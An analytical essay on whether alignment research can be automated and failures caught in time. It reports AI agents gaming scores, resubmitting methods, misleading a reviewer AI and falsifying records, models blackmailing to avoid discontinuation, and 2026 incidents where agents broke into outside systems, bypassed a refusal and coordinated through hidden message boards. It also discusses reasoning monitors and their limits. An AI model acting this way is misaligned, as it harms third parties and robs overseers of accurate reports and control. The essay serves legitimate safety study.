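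Advocates also point to a shortage of researchers. Wen and colleagues, who include Leike, say they have far more promising ideas than people to test them. Researchers who work on well-defined problems have less time for vaguer problems that need human judgement more. A commenter on Leike's 2022 proposal thought that getting good research out of early AIs was about as important as doing the research by hand, but warned that delegation could still fail in many ways.

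Carlsmith suggests in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that developers first automate research they can check with experiments or formal methods. They would then use the results to help automate conceptual research, which is harder to check.

By January 2026 Leike had become more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that alignment increasingly looks solvable, although early models trained heavily by trial and error had shown worrying behaviour. OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests. But "just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved," he told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn't solved*. His plan needs a period in which AIs are simple enough for people to align but clever enough to make progress on superintelligence. If AIs become dangerous before they become that useful,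 the period may never come.

### How honest research could reach the wrong answer

The plan could fail because a scheming agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent. In the second case, developers would at least know they had failed and could keep the new agent switched off. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside. They argue that even if every agent is honest, the research could look convincing but be wrong, leading developers to deploy a misaligned AI that they believe is safe. Wentworth worries about the same unnoticed error, and Bowkis and colleagues explain where it might come from.

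Tasks can be crisp or fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear standards of success. Fuzzy tasks don't, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, since anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't write down a rule for it. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those that people systematically misjudge.

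Scientists have often made errors of this kind. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, despite a lack of evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists could take decades to correct this error because it endangered nobody. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, developers may discover the error only by deploying a misaligned AI.

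Two fuzzy tasks are especially important for the plan. The first is deciding what to measure. Researchers can't directly test whether an advanced AI would do serious harm, because of the King Lear problem, so they use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, signs inside the model, or experiments on weaker models deliberately made to misbehave. They then have to judge what a good result on the substitute implies about the behaviour that matters.

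Researchers working to make AI more capable have an easier time than alignment researchers, because they can see whether a new model solves more problems than the old one. A commenter on an essay by Carlsmith adds that capabilities researchers can ultimately measure their success by revenue, and can nearly always recover from a failure and try again. The commenter concludes that alignment research may be inherently harder to automate, however much effort people put into it.

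In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith finds it somewhat reassuring that other sciences also have trouble evaluating research, because companies that want to automate those sciences will work on the problem for commercial reasons. But he points out that errors in those sciences may matter less, and that the solutions could arrive too late if AI capabilities are already advancing very fast.

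The other important fuzzy task is combining evidence from many studies. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the odds that agent N+1 is safe start out even. Agent N then produces ten studies of it, and each gives a result that is three times as likely if agent N+1 is safe as if it is dangerous.

If the ten studies are independent, the odds multiply to 3^10 to 1, or 59,049 to 1, and the remaining risk is about 0.002%. If all ten rest on the same flaw, so that they are right or wrong together, they provide no more evidence than one study, so the odds are 3 to 1 and the risk is 25%. Treating them as independent would then understate the risk by a factor of more than ten thousand, even if every study were correct about everything it measured.

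A small doubt about independence is enough to do most of the damage. Suppose each study would call 75% of safe models safe, and 25% of dangerous ones. A reviewer is 95% sure, before seeing the results, that the studies are independent, and thinks there is a 5% chance that they all rest on the same flaw. All ten then come out "safe". The risk is

0.05 × 0.25 / (0.05 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.75^10)

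or about 12%. (The chance that ten independent studies would all clear a dangerous model is too small to affect the result.) The risk is this high because ten independent studies would all clear a safe model only about 6% of the time, while ten studies with a shared flaw always agree. Their agreement should make the reviewer more suspicious that they aren't independent.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. A reviewer might spot that, or might notice that two papers use the same technique. Other connections are harder to find, because a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them seem connected. The connections can also change. If agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at the same time.

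A developer could avoid some of this by relying on only a few important studies. But if an agent chooses the studies, the developer has to trust its judgement about which ones are important, and judging importance is another fuzzy task.

### Are an AI's mistakes harder to catch?

Human researchers also choose bad measures and share assumptions, so the argument against automation depends on whether AI errors are harder to catch. Bowkis and colleagues think they are, partly because of how developers train AIs. If people reward research that looks right to them, training removes only the errors they notice. More training of the same kind could make the remaining errors even harder to see.

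Agents may also make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from clues that a human reviewer wouldn't check.

Agents built from the same model are likely to share errors, as the studies of AI judges suggest. They also produce so much work that reviewers may have to hurry, and a larger set of studies contains more hidden connections. A method for aligning a superintelligence might also depend on ideas that people can't follow at all, in which case careful review wouldn't help.

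Automation could make some of this easier. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that AI agents, unlike human colleagues, leave detailed logs, written reasoning and a record of their internal activity. A company can also monitor agents continuously, which few people would tolerate. If agents take over routine work, researchers could spend more time on review, though a company might have those researchers make AI more capable instead. They compare AI tools to high-level programming languages, which let developers write more complicated software than they could in machine code while still getting roughly the behaviour they intended. This comparison is too favourable to AI tools, because engineers understand how a compiler translates their code much better than anyone understands an AI agent.

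The effect of training on human approval is the hardest reason for pessimism to overcome, because better logs don't help a reviewer whose judgement is wrong. But the size of the problem is unknown. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers miss errors in alignment research, whether by humans or AIs. Their evidence from current models is mostly of cruder misbehaviour. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The team says many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

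Developers could try to train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. For example, they might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it learns to design better tests. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn the wrong thing. People who can't judge the harder task also can't confirm that the skill carried over.

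The alternative is to break a hard judgement into easier ones, as debate does. Experts will still disagree on some of these, such as how much an experiment on a weaker model reveals about a stronger one. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain, overlapping judgements. Their criticism is notable because one of the paper's four authors, Geoffrey Irving, co-invented debate.

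They suggest several ways to make progress. One agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies. These would score highly if a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have less to read and fewer hidden connections to worry about. One team of researchers could also prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, while another team uses AI agents to help find them.

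### What AI researchers have achieved so far

The best results so far come from well-defined problems. On one of these, weak-to-strong training, AI agents built by Wen and colleagues far outdid two human researchers, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't make AI models "general-purpose alignment scientists". The company deliberately chose a problem in which a single number measured success, which made it unusually suitable for automation.

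Even so, the agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On programming questions, one ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents also found correct answers by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting how often agents could submit answers stopped them only when the limit was extremely strict.

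The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the entries. They could also understand and check the agents' ideas in far less time than inventing them would have taken, which supports Leike's premise for work of this kind. They don't expect this to last if developers reward agents only for results. Wen's team and Anthropic warn of an "alien science" whose findings people can't readily verify.

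Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried the approach on a wider range of problems in August. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know how to measure:

- agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak"
- following instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
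- deception
- making unsupported claims
- social bias
- revealing private information
- gaming a measure of success
- hiding uncertainty

Claude Opus 4.8 did the research. For each failure, four copies surveyed the literature, then five copies worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and spent about 30 minutes training a small model on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared what they had learned. They were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour or use the test data.

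The score on each test was the share of the problem that a method fixed, calculated in much the same way as the performance gap recovered. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests using the geometric mean, so an agent that made no progress on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities in mathematics, knowledge or following instructions.

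On all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. They also did better than no training in almost all the open-ended audits, in which another AI tried to provoke the misbehaviour over several turns of conversation. In further experiments, agents reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 billion and 72 billion weights.

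This is good evidence that an improvement on one substitute measure can carry over to others. However, this result depended on having several measures. When the agents could optimise only one test, their methods did not generalise.

For comparison, the researchers paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods. Each had previously written a paper on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours per idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Some of the human ideas scored zero, partly because they damaged the model's general abilities. On the four failures where at least one human idea scored above zero, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best one. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a human researcher cost $150.

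Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted one idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could learn from each attempt. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, which makes it look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good but random variation typically moved each score by 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points above the true value. The researchers add that people at leading AI companies might have done better, with more time and stronger incentives.

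They also tested whether people could help by setting the direction. Thirty runs that began with a human idea did about as well as thirty that didn't. In Wen's experiment, however, giving each agent its own vague starting direction had helped a great deal. So it is unclear how much human guidance is useful, even on crisp problems.

One of the experiments comes close to the step from agent N to agent N+1. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, with only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the same audit score that the researchers used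 for the comparison. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

The researchers confirmed that agents cheated here too, in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Some of these runs involved more than one kind of cheating. In 26 of them the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten it created training data that imitated the tests, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposal. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became the method that the researchers reported.

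The 2.4% is probably an underestimate, because Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, and a copy of a model may miss the same things as the original. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, whereas a more determined cheat would.

The study doesn't contradict Bowkis and colleagues, whose argument it cites. Chen's team chose problems with ready-made tests so that success wouldn't depend on open-ended human judgement. Other people had already used their judgement to decide which failures mattered and how to measure them. The paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the version on Anthropic's blog is called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen's team warns that new or rare failures may have no test, and that failures which appear only after days of work will be much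 slower to study. Agents may therefore make rapid progress on known failures while leaving the others untouched.

### Where assistance ends and dependence begins

Wentworth's objection in *Godzilla Strategies* mostly doesn't apply to AI research assistants, because a human remains in the loop. But he doubted that weak AIs could help enough, in a conversation with a critic who was more hopeful about using them to align stronger ones. The critic pointed out that alignment researchers already use AI whenever they search Google, and thought that AIs too weak to be frightening could contribute at least half of the productivity in alignment research.

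Wentworth replied that doubling productivity would probably not decide the outcome. He expected people either to solve alignment without the extra help or to fall short by a factor of more than ten. The critic largely agreed, but thought that AI might do 90% or more of the work, and was less hopeful than Wentworth about the alternatives. Wentworth accepted that this was where they differed.

Their percentages and factors are connected. If AI takes over a share *a* of the work and does it instantly, the work goes faster by a factor of

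1 / (1 − *a*)

This is 2 when AI does half the work, 10 when it does 90%, and 100 when it does 99%. If Wentworth is right about the size of the shortfall, AI would have to do more than 90% of the work to make a difference. He was speaking off the cuff and gave no evidence for the factor of ten. If the shortfall is smaller, ordinary assistants might be enough.

A human could do a tenth of the work and still be in charge, provided that the tenth included checking the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that a study takes a researcher 100 hours to carry out and 20 hours to check. If AI carries out every study and she checks them all, she works five times as fast. To work ten times as fast, she has to check each study in ten hours or leave half of them unchecked. Leike hopes that checking takes little time. Where it doesn't, the researcher can gain more speed only by relying on research she hasn't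 checked.

She also becomes dependent if she checks everything but doesn't know what to look for. Wentworth makes this argument in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), which begins with a comedy sketch. A client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't make the client understand that this is impossible. Wentworth thinks that people who outsource alignment research to AI would be in the client's position.

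He thinks even the sketch is too optimistic, because it starts with a real expert in the room. An ignorant client, like the eight-year-old employer, may instead hire someone equally ignorant or someone happy to hide the problems. Similarly, people who can't recognise good alignment research can't reliably train an AI to produce it, and they won't try again because they won't notice that they have failed.

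Wentworth gives a deliberately crude example. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it proposed, and the model merely predicts what text would usually follow such a question on the internet. A colleague inspects the model's internals and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Their boss therefore trusts the answer, even though it has nothing to do with whether the plan is good.

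A reviewer of the essay replied that Wentworth hadn't addressed the main reason for hope, that validating an idea is easier than coming up with it. If people could never recognise a good idea that they couldn't have invented, even someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. The reviewer thought that a very cautious developer might benefit from the approach by moving one step at a time, but that a reckless one might ask its own AI for a plan and follow reckless advice.

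The reviewer is surely right that people can often judge work they couldn't have done, and the experiments by Wen and Chen support this for tasks with a clear test. But Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with cases where human judgement fails, and even experts' judgement can fail, as it did when physicists accepted the aether. How far people can rely on automated alignment research depends on how much of it involves such cases, which nobody has measured.

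Wentworth advises people to become better clients by learning more about alignment, especially the problems that would arise with AI much smarter than humans. He expects even partial knowledge to help. The boss in his example would have been more likely to notice the mistake if he had thought about failures other than deception.

Automation may make this knowledge harder to keep. Chan and colleagues warn that people who no longer write the code or run the experiments may lose the detailed understanding needed to find errors. A company may also employ fewer researchers, or give them less time to make decisions. Its staff could then come to depend on AI without anyone deciding that they should.

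The paper therefore recommends that companies track how their researchers spend their time, how much they use AI for high-stakes decisions, and how many errors in AI-generated work escaped review. If the use of AI for such decisions and the number of known errors rose together, the company would have reason to worry. A fall in known errors would not be as strong a reason to relax, because reviewers might only have become worse at finding them.

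## Have failures been noticed and repaired in time?

Wentworth's argument depends on people being unable to recover from errors in managing a far more capable AI. If they can recover, an unreliable plan may still work, because developers can fix what goes wrong and try again. Several researchers have become more hopeful for this reason. A series of accidents in 2026 gives some idea of how quickly developers notice their mistakes.

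### Learning from small failures

Jan Leike is optimistic because he expects models to reach the level of a human alignment researcher through many small improvements. He argues in *Alignment is not solved* that developers can therefore adapt their safeguards "incrementally with our models". A developer who finds a fault in one model can correct it before releasing the next, which will probably be similar enough for the correction to remain useful.

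Leike describes such a correction in the same essay. In early 2025 the behaviour of new models worried him enough to write an internal memo at Anthropic, which he admits "didn't age well". Early versions of Claude Opus 4 were deceptive at record rates, and most leading models would blackmail people in simulations to avoid being discontinued. Anthropic added training material to address this kind of misbehaviour. Leike says it fell to essentially zero starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September.

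The models might only have learned to recognise tests. Anthropic looked for signs of this inside Opus 4.5 and removed a set of training data that had made the model much more aware of being tested. The finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned, so Leike thinks test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement. He still calls the audits behind these results very imperfect.

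According to Transformer, Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He expects that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because he thinks no single model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He argues that new models need enormous amounts of capital, improve relatively slowly during training, and have so far followed a smooth trend.

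In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. He thinks current models are more aligned than he had expected, so he is more hopeful about using them to monitor stronger ones. The new estimate is his personal judgement, made before that year's accidents.

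Researchers also cause failures on purpose. They build AI models in which they can provoke misalignment and see which remedies work. These are called "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other easily studied species that biologists use. Researchers can use them to practise on some problems before those problems turn up in a released model.

### The first critical try

In his list for MIRI, Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems, and he thinks they could solve alignment with a century and unlimited retries. For decades, most neural networks used a complicated function inside each artificial neuron, until researchers found that a much simpler one worked better. Like the physicists who believed in the aether, these researchers could be wrong for that long without causing a disaster.

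At some point, however, somebody will run a system that could kill everyone if misaligned. Yudkowsky argues that developers have to get alignment right on this "first critical try", because after a failure nobody would be left to learn from it. A system can have this ability without being permitted to do anything dangerous. One of his examples is an AI that can get onto the internet without authorisation and build something smarter than itself on hacked computers.

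He also doubts that success with weaker systems would prepare developers for that attempt. Besides the King Lear problem, some faults may first appear in a system able to kill everyone, and others may return after an early fix seemed to remove them.

Yudkowsky offers a rough guess, using made-up numbers, at how many alignment problems would appear late. If a superintelligence would have 20 such problems, and deliberately deceiving its developers is about the tenth to emerge as models improve, then about ten more would emerge after developers first see deception.

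Researchers have seen deception in models too weak to do catastrophic harm. This favours the optimists, since people found the problem early enough to study it. But if Yudkowsky's guess about the order in which problems appear is right, roughly half of them haven't appeared yet. Model organisms could let researchers study some of these early. This would be enough only if researchers foresaw every dangerous problem, reproduced it in the right form, and found a solution that still worked on the real system.

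Both sides agree that people can survive the failures of weak systems. Garriga-Alonso expects the steps to more capable systems to stay small enough that people can recover from every failure, while Yudkowsky expects one of those steps to lead to a failure they can't recover from. Small steps alone don't settle the disagreement, because they make people safer only if noticeable warning signs come before such a failure.

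### Four incidents in 2026

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's fullest account is *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

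Three Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests that Anthropic ran with an outside firm, Irregular, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reported that Google's Gemini did the same to three companies in another Irregular test, and that Irregular told Google in late July. Google publicly confirmed the Gemini break-ins in September, after a Wall Street Journal report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

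| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When it told others | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July, after warning signs from May | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face made on 20 July | Public on 21 July | Monitoring of reasoning in more training and tests, clearer rules on who can stop a run |
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | On record by 12 August | Emailed the Australian agency on 10 September | Deadlines for publishing incidents, announced by 18 September and not specific to this case |
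| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 23–24 July | Contacted the organisations on 27 July, public on 30 July | Stopped cyber tests on 23 July, planned more monitoring and stricter checks on testing firms |
| Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Late July, from Irregular | Companies informed on an unstated date, public on 18 September | Worked with Irregular on changes to its testing |

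Optimists can point out that developers found these failures, stopped the activity and changed their procedures. OpenAI deactivated the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and restricted access to it. None of the incidents did irreversible harm on a large scale. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor". OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records.

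OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July also prompted Anthropic to start its own review two days later. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs and found six, or about 1 in 23,500, in which Claude had entered real systems. Optimists hope for this kind of learning, in which one company's failure helps another find its own.

### What the delays show

The same review supports the critics, because Anthropic's earliest incidents had gone unnoticed for at least twelve weeks. The two victims that Anthropic initially reached hadn't noticed them either. Anthropic had records of every run and says monitoring them in real time would have revealed the problem sooner. Without the accident at OpenAI, Anthropic might have taken even longer to look.

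OpenAI had earlier chances to notice its problem. Agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for each other on 12 May, and in late May an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet use. The leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know about the messages or didn't grasp their importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

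On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. Staff repaired the affected service and in the process wiped the agents' message board, without understanding what it was. The repair did not change the agents' tendency to cooperate against the rules, and by 8 July they had set up another board. Yudkowsky had warned that problems might return after a first fix, and this one returned within days.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert, and had already stopped the activity on its systems when the two companies spoke, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

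Whether people can recover from an error like this depends on how fast they react. The new message board appeared on 8 July, and by 11 July hundreds of agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, eleven days after the board appeared. OpenAI could recover because the harm was limited. If three days had been enough for the agents to do something irreversible, a company with the same reaction time could not have recovered.

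OpenAI has since tried to shorten that time. Staff are now supposed to pause any activity that triggers the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also says that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It hadn't run such monitors on these tests. The claim may overstate how well they would have worked, because OpenAI had used hindsight from this incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. But it suggests that developers could have caught the attack in time with methods they already had.

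This remedy works only while a model's reasoning remains informative. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

Noticing an error also doesn't guarantee that the people who need to repair it will hear about it. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. Until then, anyone else who found the same weakness could have tried to use it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government.

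In another case, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. It then promised a framework for reporting them (MLex, *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks*, 2026). By 18 September it had reportedly committed to publishing incidents within six working days of their being ready for disclosure, or twelve if they need a minor investigation.

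Google gave a different reason for not announcing the Gemini incidents. According to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*, it said it didn't need to because its safety measures had worked, as the model stopped once it identified the companies as real. That may be a fair description of what Gemini did, but if every developer had kept quiet about failures it considered harmless, Anthropic would have had less reason to search its records in July. For the industry to learn from failures, companies need to report small ones as well as large ones.

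### Who investigates when there is too much to read?

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack. Ajeya Cotra, who devised the story of the eight-year-old employer, and a colleague came from METR, which evaluates AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

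The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records of what agents had thought and done, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They could not read them all, so they gave most of the work to AI analysts, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators often had to accept conclusions they couldn't properly check. They took some time to notice several of the AI analysts' mistakes, and they expect that others remain.

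The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also made up about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, though no human could have covered so much material in six days.

This only partly matches the situation that worries Wentworth, because the investigators' problem was that they had too much evidence to review. They could still check a sample and catch some of the analysts' mistakes, which people overseeing a superintelligence might not be able to do.

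The agents had also experimented with falsifying the records. The false entries the investigators found, in about 7% of the records, were all small and obvious tests. In these cases, the agents were trying to fool the program scoring their work rather than human readers. The investigators say they might have missed more skilful falsifications. An agent that set out to deceive people could make a failure much harder to find afterwards.

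### Why neither side can claim the evidence

Both sides would have expected roughly this record. Yudkowsky's argument allows for any number of survivable failures before the critical one, so surviving four isn't evidence against it. The optimists don't claim that developers catch every failure promptly, so a delay of several weeks doesn't refute them. The delays should lower anyone's opinion of how well developers were monitoring their systems in the first half of 2026, but monitoring can improve.

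The systems were also not far more capable than their overseers. They were very good at hacking, but people could still read their reasoning and see what they had done wrong and why. Optimists and their critics are closer on whether oversight will get harder as models surpass humans than their estimates of extinction risk suggest. Leike says that alignment researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt, who has found that simple methods of oversight work better than he expected, told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond humans.

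Mistakes in the tests make the incidents harder to interpret. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, Anthropic had wrongly told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so it regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Google blamed a bug in the testing environment. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had deliberately left off some of the safeguards it applies to released models. Its models had also never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Developers can fix a test like this without learning whether they can fix a model's motives.

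The Medicare breach is harder to explain this way. The agent had an ordinary research task, met a refusal and bypassed it. The agent too lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, but nobody had asked it to attack anything.

The three Claude models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four runs that it was in a real system, but this didn't make it stop. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but persuaded itself it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped. This fits the optimists' view that models improve as developers learn, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. The behaviour of Opus 4.7 also shows a limit of Leike's January results, since a type of misbehaviour can nearly disappear from a company's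 audits while a later model misbehaves in a situation the audits didn't cover.

The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody can count unnoticed failures. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) mentions that Anthropic has already reported a fourth incident since its July review. Developers could estimate how many failures they are missing by having two teams search the same records independently. Suppose one team finds ten failures, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40%, so its eight failures are probably about 40% of all the failures, which would make the total about 20. Together the teams found 14, which leaves about six unnoticed. But if both teams rely on similar AI analysts, their lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate will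 be too low. The estimate would also leave out any failure that neither team could recognise.

It is also too early to know whether the repairs have worked. The independent review did not cover OpenAI's remedies. According to The Decoder, METR has asked for deeper investigations that would trace misbehaviour to its origins in training and check whether a developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Leike expects that AI may soon improve much faster as it takes over more of the research, which could leave developers less time to learn from one model before running the next.

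## Can safety be established before the system is built?

Developers who can't count on repairing mistakes in time would need to know that a system is safe before they run it. Several papers claim to prove that nobody can know this about a superintelligence. The best known, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), builds on a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

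### The proof

The halting problem is to find one procedure that correctly determines, for any computer program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Turing proved that no such procedure exists.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) use a story about a library catalogue to explain why no program can correctly predict whether every program will halt. The catalogue is supposed to state whether each book will have a sequel. One author looks up her own book and does the opposite of what she reads, so the entry is always wrong. A programmer can defeat any halting-predictor in the same way, by writing a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted.

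Alfonseca and colleagues use this to show that a perfect harm-checker can't exist either:

1. Suppose someone has a checker that takes any program and any input and always says correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program that runs in isolation, so that it can't hurt anyone, and ask whether it ever finishes.
3. Write a new program that runs the old one and then, if the old one finishes, does something harmful.
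4. The new program harms people if the old one finishes, and otherwise doesn't.
5. The checker's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether the old one finishes. The checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

For example, the old program might search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists. The checker would have to settle that question to determine whether the new program is dangerous.

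Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result beyond harm to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property. Examples include "never acts outside a permitted set" and "never prints the letter X", but the theorem doesn't apply to features of the program's text, such as its length.

### From every program to one superintelligence

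The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that must work on every possible program, and a superintelligence would be only one program. To apply the proof to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could simulate any program on any input and that it has at least one harmful operation available. They quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber can also carry out any program. But a person who works through a program on paper doesn't have to act on its final instruction. The proof applies to a machine that carries out the instructions of any program it simulates, and a superintelligence doesn't have to work that way.

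The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge made a similar objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), pointing out that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs. Even Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes advanced AI can't be controlled, noted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

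The claim has also softened. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an early version of the paper, called containment impossible in principle. The published version calls only *total* containment impossible, and adds that in practice people would have to accept some small rate of error. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond the published claim.

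One of the paper's examples now favours its critics. A "busy beaver" is the program that writes the most symbols before it stops, among all programs of a given size on a very simple machine. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues mentioned about 40 programs of size five for which nobody had determined whether they ever stop. Three years later an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled every remaining case and proved that the reigning champion, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, is the busy beaver of that size. People had answered, for one set of programs, a question that no procedure can answer for all of them. Those programs are minute compared with an AI, so this shows only that the theorem doesn't rule out answers for particular programs.

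### Extending the proof to overseers

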